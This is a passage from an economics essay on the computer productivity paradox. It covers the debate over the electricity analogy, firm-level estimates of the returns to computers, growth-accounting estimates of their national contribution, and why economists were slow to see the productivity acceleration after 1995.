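Triplett argued against the electricity analogy by comparing prices. The price of computing power had fallen more than two-thousandfold in about 45 years, while electricity prices began to fall only in the fourth decade of electric power. He thought this difference reversed the order in which people found uses for the two technologies. Electricity was at first used for new things, such as letting manufacturers build away from rivers, while old waterwheels stayed in use because they were cheaper. Computers became cheap so quickly that they replaced mechanical calculators almost at once. Businesses computerised their most valuable tasks first, and each further fall in price led them to computerise less valuable ones. If so, the largest gains had already come, and waiting longer would not bring a surge in productivity.

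David replied that the relevant price is that of computing services, which include software, because users buy those rather than raw speed, and new software absorbs much of the extra speed. The economist Daniel Sichel estimated that the price of computer services fell by 7.9% a year from 1987 to 1993. David looked for an equally early period in the history of electricity and chose 1892 to 1902, when the price of electricity fell by only 1.3% a year. It fell by 6.8% a year over the following decade and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. His figures show that the two rates were not a thousandfold apart, but also that computing got cheaper about six times as fast at what he called the comparable stage. His better reply was that price had not been the main obstacle, because firms had to alter everything around the motor.

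The parallel also depends on when one starts counting. Companies had been buying computers since the 1950s, so by Triplett's count computers had already had four decades, about as long as factories took to benefit from central power stations. David counted from the memory chip and the microprocessor, which he could defend because computers were still a small share of business equipment in 1979. Steam involves a similar choice. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines more than fifty years before Watt's patent, and counting from Newcomen makes the lag about a century and a half. Because the length of a lag depends on which plausible starting date one chooses, it is a poor guide to when the next lag will end.

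### Waiting for Godot

The argument for waiting longer is also hard to refute during the wait. The comparison with the dynamo gave people a more respectable version of the excuse that Solow had called a cop-out. Alan Blinder and Richard Quandt called their 1997 paper on information technology *Waiting for Godot*. According to David, they accepted that computers might greatly raise TFP growth in the long run, but found the "long run" too vague for people who have to manage an economy. Counting forty years from the first power stations gives the early 1920s, and counting forty years from the microprocessor gives about 2010. David never committed himself to 2010 or any other date, so no slow year could have proved him wrong.

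His explanation was easier to test than his timing. If the gains come from rebuilding, firms that reorganise around computers should do better than firms that only buy them, and economists in the 1990s looked for this pattern in data on individual companies. Much later, others built a model of the delay, the productivity J-curve, that let them estimate how much growth the official figures miss during it.

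By 2000 David no longer treated the long lag as a rival explanation to mismeasurement, because a changeover of this kind also fills the shops with new products, which statisticians are slow to add to their price indexes. Triplett had objected that supermarkets added products faster before 1972 than after, but David thought Triplett had ignored how quickly new products replaced old ones. By a rough calculation, new products rose from 9% of a supermarket's range in the mid-1970s to 46% in 1992, though this relies on a guess that the average store took half of all the products launched.

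His other change was to put some of the blame on the personal computer. In the 1980s, personal computers replaced machines built for one job, such as the dedicated word processors of the 1970s, because they were more flexible. Companies then spent heavily on training and support so that people could use personal computers for particular tasks. Many firms kept their mainframes and used the new machines as terminals, much as factories had once kept their old shafts alongside the new motors. David now hoped for gains from purpose-built devices and from networks that would push companies into reorganising. On this account, the computer industry had taken a costly path that might change, but not through the passage of time alone.

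### Technologies that never paid off

A further problem with arguing from electricity and steam is that historians chose them because they succeeded. Suppose twenty inventions each spread for two decades without any visible effect on productivity, and five of them later transform the economy. An invention in that position had a one in four chance of doing so. But historians write about the five, so their readers see that every great technology went through a long disappointing phase, and may conclude that disappointment is a good sign. The other fifteen are forgotten or remembered as failures, and nobody counts their years without effect as a lag.

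Economists' definition of a general-purpose technology has the same bias, because they can tell that a technology has wide uses and improves other technologies only after it has done so. David and Wright cite a list that runs from the waterwheel and the railway to lasers and the internet, and they worry that it is too long for history to have held so many revolutions. They don't mention that it contains only successes. David did write that a transition may waste resources on "blind alleys" that firms eventually abandon, and he compared people's hopes for computers to the early hope that atomic power would be too cheap to meter. But he did not collect such cases and compare them with the dynamo.

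How much this matters depends on how the precedent is used. Some people in 1990 argued that twenty years of computers without a productivity boom proved that computers were a disappointment, and the dynamo is enough to refute that as a single counterexample. Estimating the chance that a boom would come also requires counting the technologies that never produced one. The computer had better prospects than most of those, since it was still getting cheaper and firms were still buying more of it each year, but the history of the dynamo doesn't show how much better.

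## 1991 to 2003: large returns in firms, small effects in the national accounts

Economists needed data on individual firms' computer spending to test David's explanation and see whether the gains grew with time, but such data were scarce in the 1980s. The first researchers found no payoff. Others, with more and newer data, found returns so high that they were hard to believe. In 1994, two economists calculated that even returns like these would barely have changed national growth.

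### The early studies

Gary Loveman and a second team each studied data on 60 business units from the early 1980s, and neither found any sign that computers had raised output, as Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000) recount in *Computing Productivity*.

A study of sixty units would probably have missed a normal return on computers, though it might have detected a very large one. Suppose computers make up 1% of a unit's costs and earn exactly what they cost. A unit with twice as many computers as an otherwise identical one will then produce about 0.7% more. If output also varies by 10% from unit to unit for other reasons, the average of sixty units has a standard error of 1.3%, nearly twice the effect.

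In *Assessing the Productivity of Information Technology Equipment in U.S. Manufacturing Industries*, Morrison and Berndt (1991) used annual figures for broad manufacturing industries from 1952 to 1986 to estimate how much an extra dollar of office and information-technology equipment saved on other production costs. They then compared the saving with the cost of the equipment. With some exceptions, the equipment saved less than it cost in 1986, so the industries had bought too much of it. It had very little effect on technical progress. More equipment went with higher demand for labour in half of the fourteen industries and lower demand in the other half, but the effect grew over time in all of them.

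Morrison (1997) extended the data to 1991 in an article with the same title. Firms had strong reasons to invest in the late 1970s, before the excess spending of the 1980s that Leonard had reported. By the end of the 1980s, higher returns and falling prices justified the spending again, except, on Leonard's account, in durable goods. Morrison's findings changed as the data covered later years, so they don't support a verdict on computers in general. Industry totals also combine firms that used their computers well with firms that wasted them.

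### Eighty-one cents a year on the dollar

Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt avoided the second problem with an annual survey from the International Data Corporation, a market-research company. The survey covered 367 large firms from 1987 to 1991, and these firms produced about $1.8 trillion of output in 1991. Brynjolfsson and Hitt circulated the results in 1993 as *New Evidence on the Returns to Information Systems* and published them in 1996 as *Paradox Lost?*

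They estimated a production function, an equation that relates a firm's output to its inputs. In its simplest form it is

output = A × (ordinary capital)^a × (labour)^b × (computer capital)^c

where A covers everything that the inputs do not explain. The exponent c, called an elasticity, is the percentage by which output rises when a firm has 1% more computer capital. Statisticians choose the exponents that best fit the differences among the firms. To turn c into a return, take a made-up firm with $1,000 million of output, $20 million of computers and an elasticity of 0.0162. If it buys 1% more computers, or $200,000 worth, output rises by 0.0162%, or $162,000. Each extra dollar of computers adds 81 cents of output a year.

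Brynjolfsson and Hitt's actual estimate was the same 81%. They also found that spending on computer staff produced at least as much output, dollar for dollar, as spending on other labour. They concluded that the productivity paradox had disappeared by 1991, at least in their sample, and thought earlier researchers had missed this because their data were older and covered fewer firms. Frank Lichtenberg (1993), in *The Output Contributions of Computer Equipment and Personnel*, got similar results for 1988 to 1991, but he drew partly on the same survey, so his study is not fully independent confirmation.

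*Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (Oliner and Sichel, 1994) estimated that from 1970 to 1992 a business had to earn 37 cents a year on each dollar of computers to do as well as it would with other equipment. About 12 cents covered the use of the money, and another 24 cents covered the machine's rapid loss of value. A firm earning 81 cents on the dollar should keep buying computers until the next one earns only what it costs, but the 367 firms had apparently stopped far short of that. Gordon asked what had prevented them from investing more. He also wondered why, if computers were such a bargain, *Fortune* and *Business Week* had published so many articles about firms that struggled to use them.

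Some of the gap may be statistical error. The 95% confidence interval around the 81% runs from about 40% to about 120%, so the true return could have been close to the normal 37%. Two other explanations have received more attention. The firms may have had large costs that the survey missed, which would make computers a much worse investment than they seemed, or firms that were already better run may have bought more computers.

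### Comparing firms over seven years

For their 2000 paper, Brynjolfsson and Hitt used a different source, a company that tracked individual pieces of computer equipment at about 25,000 sites. They matched its records with the published accounts of about 600 large firms from 1987 to 1994. These firms produced roughly 15% of American output, but the sample left out most banks and insurers, which use computers heavily.

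This time they looked at growth. They calculated each firm's total factor productivity (TFP) growth by the usual formula, but left computers out of its capital, and estimated how much TFP growth rose with growth in the firm's computer capital. Computers cost the firms in the sample about 1% of the value of their output. An elasticity of 0.01 would therefore mean that computers added only as much to output as they cost, and so did not raise TFP once they were counted as capital. A higher elasticity would mean that they did.

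They repeated the calculation for changes over one year, two years and so on up to seven:

| Years between the two figures | Elasticity, basic method | Elasticity, with instruments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.034 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| 6 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.036 |

In the basic estimates, computers earn about a normal return over one year and nearly three times that over seven. The three-year estimate does not fit this pattern, and the seven-year estimate uses only 488 observations and has a standard error of 0.015. A different method, which allows for firms adjusting their workforce to their output, gave estimates that rise more smoothly, from 0.009 to 0.044.

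Brynjolfsson and Hitt argued that firms need several years to make the organisational changes that let them profit from computers. But random error in the data could produce the same pattern. If a surveyor misses a few machines one year and finds them the next, the firm appears to have bought computers when it hasn't, and such errors pull the estimate toward zero. They matter less over seven years than over one, because the firm's real purchases over seven years are much larger than the errors. If these errors explain the pattern, the long-run figure was the accurate one and the payoff was not delayed.

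The last column of the table gives estimates made with instruments, which are variables that predict computer purchases but shouldn't affect productivity in any other way. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's instruments included bond yields and whether a firm had already connected its personal computers to a network. Because the estimates rely only on the purchases these variables predict, they are free of random error in the computer data. Brynjolfsson and Hitt saw an upward trend here too, but the figures hardly support it. The estimates rise from 0.020 to 0.034 over the first three lengths, are back at 0.019 at five years and peak at 0.036 only at seven years, where the sample is smallest. The instruments were also weak, as Brynjolfsson and Hitt admitted. Still, the evidence that computers brought high returns is better than the evidence that firms had to wait for them.

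### What else firms had to buy

Erwin Diewert and Ann Marie Smith studied a wholesaler that computerised its inventory and then reorganised the way it handled stock. Its total factor productivity grew by more than 9% a quarter. The firm held much less of each product but carried proportionately more products, so its total inventory hardly changed, and most of the gain would not have shown up in that total.

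Economists call this kind of spending complementary investment. It includes redesigned work, retraining and new software, and firms' accounts rarely show it as an asset. When firms make these investments alongside computers and the spending isn't counted, a production function attributes the resulting output to the computers. Brynjolfsson and Hitt tried to estimate how much uncounted spending would bring the return on computers down to a normal level.

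Brynjolfsson and Hitt first corrected for misclassified costs. They assumed that for every computer in the records, another had been missed and counted as ordinary capital. A 1996 industry study had also found that software and operating costs, including staff, could come to five times the cost of the hardware. After both corrections, a dollar spent on computing returned about $1.20 in the short run and $1.80 in the long run, where $1.00 would be normal. Software and other technical items missing from the data altogether could explain the remaining excess only if firms had spent about $6.50 on them for every dollar of recorded computers. Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that implausible and concluded that the missing input was largely organisational.

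That conclusion was reached by elimination. But if reorganisation earns the same return as computers, firms must have spent an equally implausible sum on it. The evidence for such sums comes from other work. Timothy Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt measured organisational change directly and linked computers to workplaces that relied more on skilled employees. Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Shinkyu Yang studied share prices and found that investors valued a company's computers at far more than they cost, which would make sense if each computer came with a large investment that the accounts left out. Neither result proves that the spending took place. Investors may have overvalued computers, or may have been paying for good management.

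### Better firms and pencils

The harder objection is that well-run companies may both grow faster and buy more computers, in which case a comparison across companies would overstate the effect of computers by including the effect of good management.

Comparing each firm with itself a year earlier removes any difference between firms that stays the same, and it shows how large the problem may be. In the survey data behind the 81% return, the elasticity was about 0.025 across firms, but in the year-to-year changes it was −0.0015, with a standard error of 0.004, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the newer data it fell from 0.030 to 0.012 and remained statistically significant. Some of the drop must come from random error, which affects one-year comparisons most, but permanent differences between firms could account for the rest.

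Comparisons over several years also remove permanent differences between firms, and they gave high estimates. But they can't separate the effect of computers from the effect of management that improves while a firm is buying them. Brynjolfsson and Hitt acknowledged that this possibility was very hard to examine. Their best evidence against it came from adding research spending, which innovative firms also tend to increase, to the calculation. The estimated effect of computers barely changed, and the effect of research did not grow with the length of the comparison.

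Economists who studied wages had the same argument. Alan Krueger had shown that Americans who used computers at work in the late 1980s earned 10 to 15% more than similar workers who did not. John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke confirmed the premium in German surveys, which also recorded what other tools people used. Workers who used pencils earned a large premium as well, and so did those who worked sitting down. Giving a labourer a pencil would not raise his wage by a tenth, so the premiums probably arise because employers give desks, pencils and computers to people they would pay well anyway.

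The pencil result shows that comparing users with non-users can produce a large wage premium for almost any tool that well-paid workers use. Krueger's figure is therefore weak evidence of how much computers add, though it doesn't follow that computers are useless. Nobody ran quite the same test on companies, such as checking whether firms with more expensive office furniture also looked more productive. The research-spending comparison comes closest.

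### Share times growth

Oliner, at the Federal Reserve Board, and Sichel, at the Brookings Institution, asked how much computers could have added to national growth if they earned only a normal return. They used the growth formula, in which an input's contribution to growth equals its share of income multiplied by its growth rate.

After adjustment for quality, the stock of computers in American business was more than four hundred times as large in 1992 as in 1970. In his survey *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* (1993), Brynjolfsson wrote that the computing power delivered to the economy had increased more than a hundredfold since 1970.

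The share was tiny. Nobody can observe what computers earn inside a firm, so Oliner and Sichel multiplied the value of the stock by the 37 cents that each dollar of it had to earn every year. Averaged over 1970 to 1992, this came to 0.6% of the income of private nonfarm business, and it never exceeded 1.1%. The contribution to growth is then roughly

0.6% × 27.6% a year = 0.16 percentage points a year

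Total output grew by 2.77% a year, of which capital other than computers contributed 1.00 percentage points, labour 0.95 and total factor productivity 0.67. The contribution of computers rose from 0.09 points in the 1970s to 0.21 in 1980–1992, but the contribution of other capital fell by more over the same period, perhaps because firms were buying computers in place of other machines.

Computers and the equipment attached to them made up 2% of the net stock of business equipment and buildings in 1993, compared with about 18% for railways in 1890. Oliner and Sichel replied to Solow that computers were not everywhere, at least not by the measure used in the formula. They measured the share in current dollars to avoid the distortion that Baily and Gordon had found in the 1982 prices. In 1993, computers were 17.8% of business investment in 1987 prices but 7.6% in current dollars.

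Gordon, who discussed the paper when they presented it, compared computers to the television host Oprah Winfrey. He said the net worth of her company had grown by perhaps 50% a year, and nobody had asked why this had not revived national productivity. Gregory Mankiw wondered whether a formula meant for small changes was accurate for so large a rise in the stock of computers. Sichel answered that they had applied it one year at a time and averaged the results, so it only had to work for changes of about 25%.

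Computers contributed even less to living standards, because much of what they earn goes to replace them. Oliner and Sichel imagined a machine that produces $6 trillion of output a year, wears out within the year and costs $6 trillion to replace. It would double the size of the economy without making anyone better off. Net of depreciation, computers added 0.06 percentage points a year to growth.

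### What if computers earned far more?

The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that computers earn a normal return, since the firm-level studies had found returns well above normal. Oliner and Sichel therefore repeated it with higher returns based on other economists' work. One case draws on Paul Romer's suggestion that one firm's investment spreads knowledge to others. Another draws on Bradford De Long and Lawrence Summers, who had found that countries that invested more in equipment grew faster and took this as a sign of similar benefits. The other two cases use Krueger's wage premium and Brynjolfsson and Hitt's estimated return of 81%.

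| Source of the assumed return | Period | Yearly return on a dollar of computers | Contribution to growth, points a year | Contribution with a normal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Long and Summers | 1970–92 | 58 cents | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Romer | 1970–92 | 74 cents | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Brynjolfsson and Hitt | 1987–91 | 81 cents | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Krueger | 1984–89 | 61 cents | 0.38 | 0.21 |

A return of 81 cents is 2.2 times the normal 37, so the contribution is 2.2 times 0.16, or 0.35. Krueger's case is based on wages. The share of employees who used computers rose from 24.6% in 1984 to 37.4% in 1989. If each new user became 15% more productive, average productivity rose by 1.92% in five years, or 0.38% a year. Oliner and Sichel thought this estimate too high even before anyone had tested whether pencil users also earned more, because it attributes the effect of workers' training to computers.

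They treated uncounted output in the same way. If statisticians missed a dollar of output for every dollar they recorded from computers, the return would double, much as in Romer's case, but the contribution would still be only about 0.32 points, compared with a slowdown of about 1.5 points after 1973.

Computing's estimated contribution to growth was larger when it included the software and staff that hardware needs. Oliner and Sichel estimated these from company budgets and software sales, and found a total contribution of 0.40 percentage points a year from 1987 to 1993. Adding communications and other information equipment raised it to 0.50 for 1987 to 1992. Nordhaus pointed out that this was more than economists had estimated for any of the commonly proposed causes of the slowdown, such as oil prices or regulation. The software estimate is rough because it relies on prices for programs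 that stayed the same from one quarter to the next, and Gordon objected that this ignores improvements in new versions.

### How both could be right

A firm's return is measured per dollar of computers, while the national contribution is measured against all output. The made-up firm from earlier had $1,000 million of output and $20 million of computers. If it adds 25% to its computers in a year, it spends $5 million. At a return of 81 cents on the dollar, that raises its output by about $4 million, or 0.4%. Holding the new machines for a year costs about $1.8 million, so only $2.2 million, or 0.2% of output, is a gain in productivity. The investment is a good one for the firm, but an economist looking at the whole country would see almost no effect.

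He will also have great trouble proving it, because confirming a rise of 0.2 points would take 225 years by the earlier rule of thumb for detecting a change in trend.

Brynjolfsson and Hitt multiplied their elasticities by the 25% annual growth of computer capital and estimated that computers added 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points a year to output growth at the firms in their sample. This overlaps with the range in the table above, so the two sides disagreed much less than their papers' titles suggest.

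This reconciliation has limits. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's highest long-run elasticity, 0.044, implies that computers contributed 1.1 points a year to growth. Labour productivity in nonfarm business was growing by only about 1.5% a year, so if that figure held for the whole economy, it would leave little room for any other source of growth. Either the highest estimates are wrong, or part of what firms gained came from their competitors, as with the two mail-order companies. Brynjolfsson and Hitt doubted the second explanation. Computers cost money, so total profits should have fallen if firms were only taking business from each other, and they had not. They thought it more likely that some of the gains went to people outside the firm. When several banks install cash machines at once, for example, customers get most of the benefit, and it does not appear in any bank's revenue. In *Beyond Computation*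 they argued that the link between computers and productivity had appeared in firms well before it appeared in the national figures.

Triplett's objection, that Solow had meant total factor productivity (TFP), also holds in part. Oliner replied that the calculations with high returns had already credited computers with a good deal of growth that would normally count as TFP, and that the amount was still small. His reply answers those who expected computers themselves to raise TFP, but it does not explain what else made TFP grow so slowly. William Dickens noted that labour economists were blaming computers for the widening gap between skilled and unskilled wages, and wondered how a technology too small to affect productivity could have done that.

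### The forecast for 2003

Oliner and Sichel also projected the contribution of hardware, software and computer staff ten years ahead. It would rise from 0.39 percentage points in 1993 to 0.44 in 2003 if the inputs kept growing at their average pace of the previous nine years. At the fast pace of 1993 it would reach 0.56, and at the slower pace of 1988 to 1993 it would fall to 0.27. Even in the best case, computing's share of income would be only 2.8%, so they expected no large pickup.

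Oliner and Sichel then tried a scenario based on David's account of the dynamo. Surveys showed that 47% of workers used a computer in 1993, close to the halfway mark after which factories had begun to gain from electricity. If the return on computers, net of depreciation, rose from 13% to 49% over the decade, computers' contribution to growth would reach nearly one percentage point in 2003. They doubted that returns had begun to rise this way. Firms that had discovered such profits would be rushing to buy computers, yet the stock had grown by 18% a year since 1990, about half the pace of the early 1980s.

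The economists who discussed the paper disagreed. Gordon thought that the best uses of computers had already been found. He questioned how much more they could do for mining, farming, restaurants or haircuts, and admitted that e-mail had reduced his own output. Nordhaus thought it was too early to judge, because computers were a new form of intelligence and early returns could be a poor guide if firms still had obstacles to overcome. William Brainard added that returns might rise as computers spread, because a network becomes more valuable as more people join it.

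Unlike most people in this dispute, Oliner and Sichel wrote down what would change their minds. They said that if a surge was coming, researchers should find firms adopting radically new uses of computers on a large scale, and the stock of computers should start to grow much faster. Anyone could look up the growth of the computer stock each year, and in 2000 Oliner and Sichel reversed their forecast.

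## 1995 to 2001: how long it took to see that growth had accelerated

American productivity growth sped up around the end of 1995, a year after Oliner and Sichel forecast that computers would bring no large pickup. For three years the official figures barely showed the change. In January 1997 they put growth in output per hour at 0.2% for 1995 and 0.7% for 1996, both below the average of the previous two decades. By January 2000, revisions had raised the 1996 figure to 2.7%.

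Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, collected the productivity figures that economists had each January. They used successive issues of the *Economic Report of the President* and estimated the latest year's fourth quarter, which was not yet out. The table gives their growth rates for nonfarm business. The last column is the long-run rate that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) was projecting at the time.

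| Figures of January | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | CBO projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 2.2% | | | | | 1.3% |
| 1996 | 0.5% | 1.1% | | | | 1.2% |
| 1997 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.7% | | | 1.2% |
| 1998 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.9% | | 1.5% |
| 1999 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 1.4% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| 2001 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 1.8% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
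| 2002 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |

An economist relying on the figures in the 1997 row had no reason to expect a boom. By 2001 the CBO had raised its projection of annual growth in output per hour from 1.2% to 2.7%. Over ten years, the higher rate yields about 16% more output per hour. The change mattered a great deal for the budget because tax revenue rises with output.

Other forecasters raised their estimates at about the same pace. The president's Council of Economic Advisers still projected productivity growth of 1.3% in January 1999 and raised that to 2.0% a year later. Blinder put the trend at 1.1% in 1997, in line with the average of the preceding 23 years. Gordon raised his estimate from 1.85% in 1999 to 2.25% in 2000 and 2.5% in 2003.

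### A false alarm in 1995

The top row of the table looks like the start of a boom, and some economists thought it was one, crediting computers, heavy investment in plant and equipment, and corporate layoffs. Late in 1995, Filardo, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, argued in *Has the Productivity Trend Steepened in the 1990s?* that they were wrong.

Filardo fitted straight trend lines to productivity and searched every possible date for a change in slope. On the official figures, trend growth had risen from 1.0% to 1.7% a year at the end of 1990, and by a standard test the probability of so clear a change arising by chance was about 2 in 1,000. But such a search can mistake a recovery for a new trend, because productivity drops below its trend in a recession and then catches up. To allow for the recession of 1990–91, he simulated 25,000 histories in which the trend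 did not change in the 1990s, and about 12 in every 1,000 showed an apparent change that clear. The adjusted test reached the usual 5% threshold only when he included the last quarter of 1994, so the result depended on the final three quarters of his data.

Another problem was that the official figures valued output at 1987 prices, which overstated growth as computers got cheaper. The 1982 prices in use when Baily and Gordon wrote had done the same. The Bureau of Economic Analysis was about to switch to chain weighting, which updates the prices every year. On chain-weighted figures, productivity had grown by about 1.1% a year since 1973, and neither of Filardo's tests found a change in trend in the 1990s. After the switch, recorded growth for 1994 fell from 2.2% to 0.5%.

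Filardo also argued that computers were too small a part of the capital stock to matter, but he miscalculated their contribution. Growth in firms' purchases of computers had risen from 20% to 32% a year, and computers were about 2% of the stock. In a footnote he multiplied the difference by 0.02 and reported an extra contribution of 0.002 percent. But 0.12 times 0.02 is 0.0024, or 0.24 percentage points, about a hundred times what he reported. With the income shares that Oliner and Sichel had used, the contribution would be nearer 0.1 points, which still isn't negligible beside an apparent acceleration of 0.7 points.

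Despite the mistake, his main conclusion was correct for the years he had studied. But growth accelerated at about the time he published, so readers who kept relying on his conclusion were soon wrong.

### Greenspan's judgement

Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, decided in 1996 that productivity was growing faster than the official figures showed. *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2012) traces how the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, came to recognise the acceleration. Its members first heard about it in anecdotes, then they, and chiefly Greenspan, came to distrust the data and the forecasts, and the revisions to the figures came last. In the meantime, some members feared that the economy was overheating. Greenspan and others replied that revolutionary gains in productivity were under way, and that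 raising rates too early would sacrifice future income (Anderson and Kliesen, 2005, *Productivity Measurement and Monetary Policymaking During the 1990s*).

He had some support from his own staff. Slifman and Corrado thanked him for comments on *Decomposition of Productivity and Unit Costs*, dated 18 November 1996. They split business output by firms' legal form and by industry, and examined productivity alongside unit costs and profits. Kahn and Rich, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, note in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (2006) that Corrado and Slifman based their view of underlying productivity on the behaviour of profits and prices.

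If an industry's recorded output per hour falls by 1% a year while its wages rise by 3%, its labour cost per unit rises by about 4% a year. If its prices rise by only 2% a year and wages start at 70% of sales, it will be losing money before the twentieth year. If the industry is still profitable, statisticians have probably overstated its prices or missed some of its output. *Bias in Productivity Measurement* (1999), an article in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' own journal, describes scholars who doubted the official productivity growth rate of about 1% a year since the late 1970s, partly because the official figures showed productivity falling in some industries.

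The implausible industry figures are good evidence that recorded growth was too low, but poor evidence that growth had recently accelerated, because they had been implausible for a long time. By Baily and Gordon's test, a measurement error explains a change only if the error itself has changed. Greenspan based his case for the acceleration on what companies told him and on the combination of low unemployment and low inflation.

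Inflation behaved as Greenspan had predicted. The St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026) reports that core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, drifted lower through 1996 and 1997 while unemployment fell to 4.7%. But low inflation can have other causes, such as cheap imports. Greenspan deflected calls for higher rates, but the committee hedged by not cutting them either, so the interest rate after inflation rose to about 3% in 1997, as high as at the peak of the 1994–95 tightening.

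Every set of figures since January 1999 has put growth in 1996 at 2.5% or more, so Greenspan was right about two years before the data showed it. But one correct call is weak evidence for his method. Kahn and Rich point out that pessimists in the late 1990s, such as the economist Stephen Roach, also distrusted the official figures, so distrust of the data could support either conclusion. Misjudging trend growth could also do serious harm. In the 1970s policymakers failed to notice that it had slowed, overestimated what the economy could produce and set interest rates too low, which is a common explanation for the double-digit inflation that followed.

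### Why the figures kept changing

The acceleration would have been hard to see even in accurate figures. Edge and colleagues note that the standard deviation of annual productivity growth is about as large as the shifts in growth in the early 1970s and the mid-1990s.

The business cycle made it harder to tell whether the trend had risen. In 2000 Gordon attributed about half of the acceleration to a temporary boom in demand, based on an estimate of how far output stood above its trend. Kahn and Rich (2003) pointed out in *Tracking the New Economy* that this estimate depended on what he assumed about the trend. If he had assumed that it had risen, he would have found output closer to it and attributed less of the acceleration to the boom. Five years of productivity data fit either explanation. Kahn and Rich thought economists did not come close to agreeing until the 2001 recession. The recession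 was the first real test, because productivity growth that depended on a boom should have collapsed when the boom ended.

The revisions were a separate cause of delay. In late 1999 the Bureau of Economic Analysis revised many years of the national accounts. Among other changes, it began to count firms' software purchases as investment, and so as part of output. Suppose firms buy $2 billion of software in an economy that produces $100 billion of other goods. If software grows by 15% and other goods by 2%, the same activity counts as 2% output growth under the old rules and about 2.25% under the new ones.

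According to the *Economic Report of the President* for 2000, the changes in method raised measured growth in real output by 0.4 points a year in 1987–1994 but by only 0.2 points in 1995–1998. The revision therefore helped to persuade forecasters that long-run growth was fast, but it also made the acceleration look slightly smaller. In a survey that autumn, forecasters said the revision had raised their long-run estimates by about 0.2 points on average. Between January 1999 and January 2000, the average estimate in the same survey rose by 0.7 points, from 1.7% to 2.4%.

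The next large revision, in August 2001, was downward. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cut growth for 1999 from 2.6% to 2.3% and for 2000 from 4.3% to 3.0%, largely because statisticians had overestimated software sales and consumer spending. Investment Executive's *Tarnished new economy loses more lustre* (2001) summarises a *New York Times* column by Jeff Madrick, who wrote that the gains of those two years had mostly been "the product of a counting error". He also pointed out that the CBO's projected budget surpluses, on which Congress had based a $1.35 trillion tax cut that year, relied on the old numbers.

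Madrick was right about the budget and about the year 2000, which had converted many sceptics. He was less persuasive on the longer trend. By his own figures, growth in 1995–2000 was nearly 2.9% a year before the revision and slightly above 2.5% after it, compared with 1.4% in 1973–1995, so about three-quarters of the acceleration remained.

### A rule that matches the forecasters

Edge and colleagues asked whether forecasters had been slow to learn, or had learned about as fast as the data allowed. They compared the published projections with a simple updating rule, a Kalman filter:

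new estimate of the trend = old estimate + gain × (this year's growth − old estimate)

The gain is the share of each surprise that the forecaster treats as a lasting change. It depends on how much the trend usually moves compared with the noise. If φ is the variance of yearly changes in the trend divided by the variance of the noise, the best gain is

gain = (φ/2) × (√(1 + 4/φ) − 1)

They used a gain of 0.115 a year, based on two other economists' estimate from data up to 1995. That gain implies that the trend typically moves about an eighth as much in a year as the noise does. If growth then jumps from 1.5% to 2.7% and stays there, the estimate of a forecaster who follows the rule takes between five and six years to rise halfway to the new rate.

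Forecasters raised their estimates faster than that after 1999 because the figures for earlier years were also revised. The rule gives a trend of 1.4% with the January 1999 figures. Growth in 1999 was 2.8%, and one more year at that rate would have raised the estimate by 0.115 times the 1.4-point gap, or about 0.16 points. The rule gives 1.9% with the January 2000 figures, so about two-thirds of the increase came from revisions to earlier years. When Edge and colleagues ran the rule on the 2004 figures, the estimates rose gradually from the mid-1990s on, with no jump in 2000.

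The rule closely reproduces the changes in the average forecast, including the dip in 1997 and the rise from 1998. It also fits the 1970s reasonably well, when the Council of Economic Advisers cut its estimate of the trend in steps, from 2.8% in 1970 to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. Recognising the slowdown took about as long as recognising the recovery.

The rule uses only past productivity growth, so its success suggests that anecdotes and theories about the new economy had little effect on the average forecast. That success doesn't show that the rule was the best way to forecast. The right gain is very uncertain. In one study that Edge and colleagues cite, the range of plausible gains includes zero, which would mean that the trend never moves. With a gain almost twice as large, the rule's estimate moves too quickly to match the forecasts, falling to 0.8% in 1997 and rising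 to 2.6% in 2001.

### Thirty-eight quarters

The wait can also be calculated from the odds. Suppose the trend is either 1.5% or 2.7% a year, and each quarter's annualized growth differs from the trend by random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. One observer thinks the two trends are equally likely, while a sceptic puts the odds at 9 to 1 against the faster one.

Each quarter's growth shifts the logarithm of the odds by

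(1.2 ÷ 2.5²) × (growth − 2.1)

where 1.2 is the gap between the trends and 2.1 is the midpoint. A quarter at 5.2% multiplies the odds in favour of the faster trend by about 1.8, and a quarter at −1.0% divides them by the same amount. If the faster trend is the true one, the average quarter comes in at 2.7% and adds 0.115, which is 1.2² ÷ (2 × 2.5²).

The sceptic's log odds must rise by 2 × ln 9, or 4.39, to go from 9 to 1 against to 9 to 1 in favour. At 0.115 a quarter, that takes about 38 quarters, or nine and a half years. The observer who started at even odds needs 19 quarters to reach 9 to 1 in favour. Both numbers are averages, and the actual time depends a great deal on luck. Even after 38 quarters of the faster trend, there is about a one in four chance that the sceptic would still think it less likely than the slower one.

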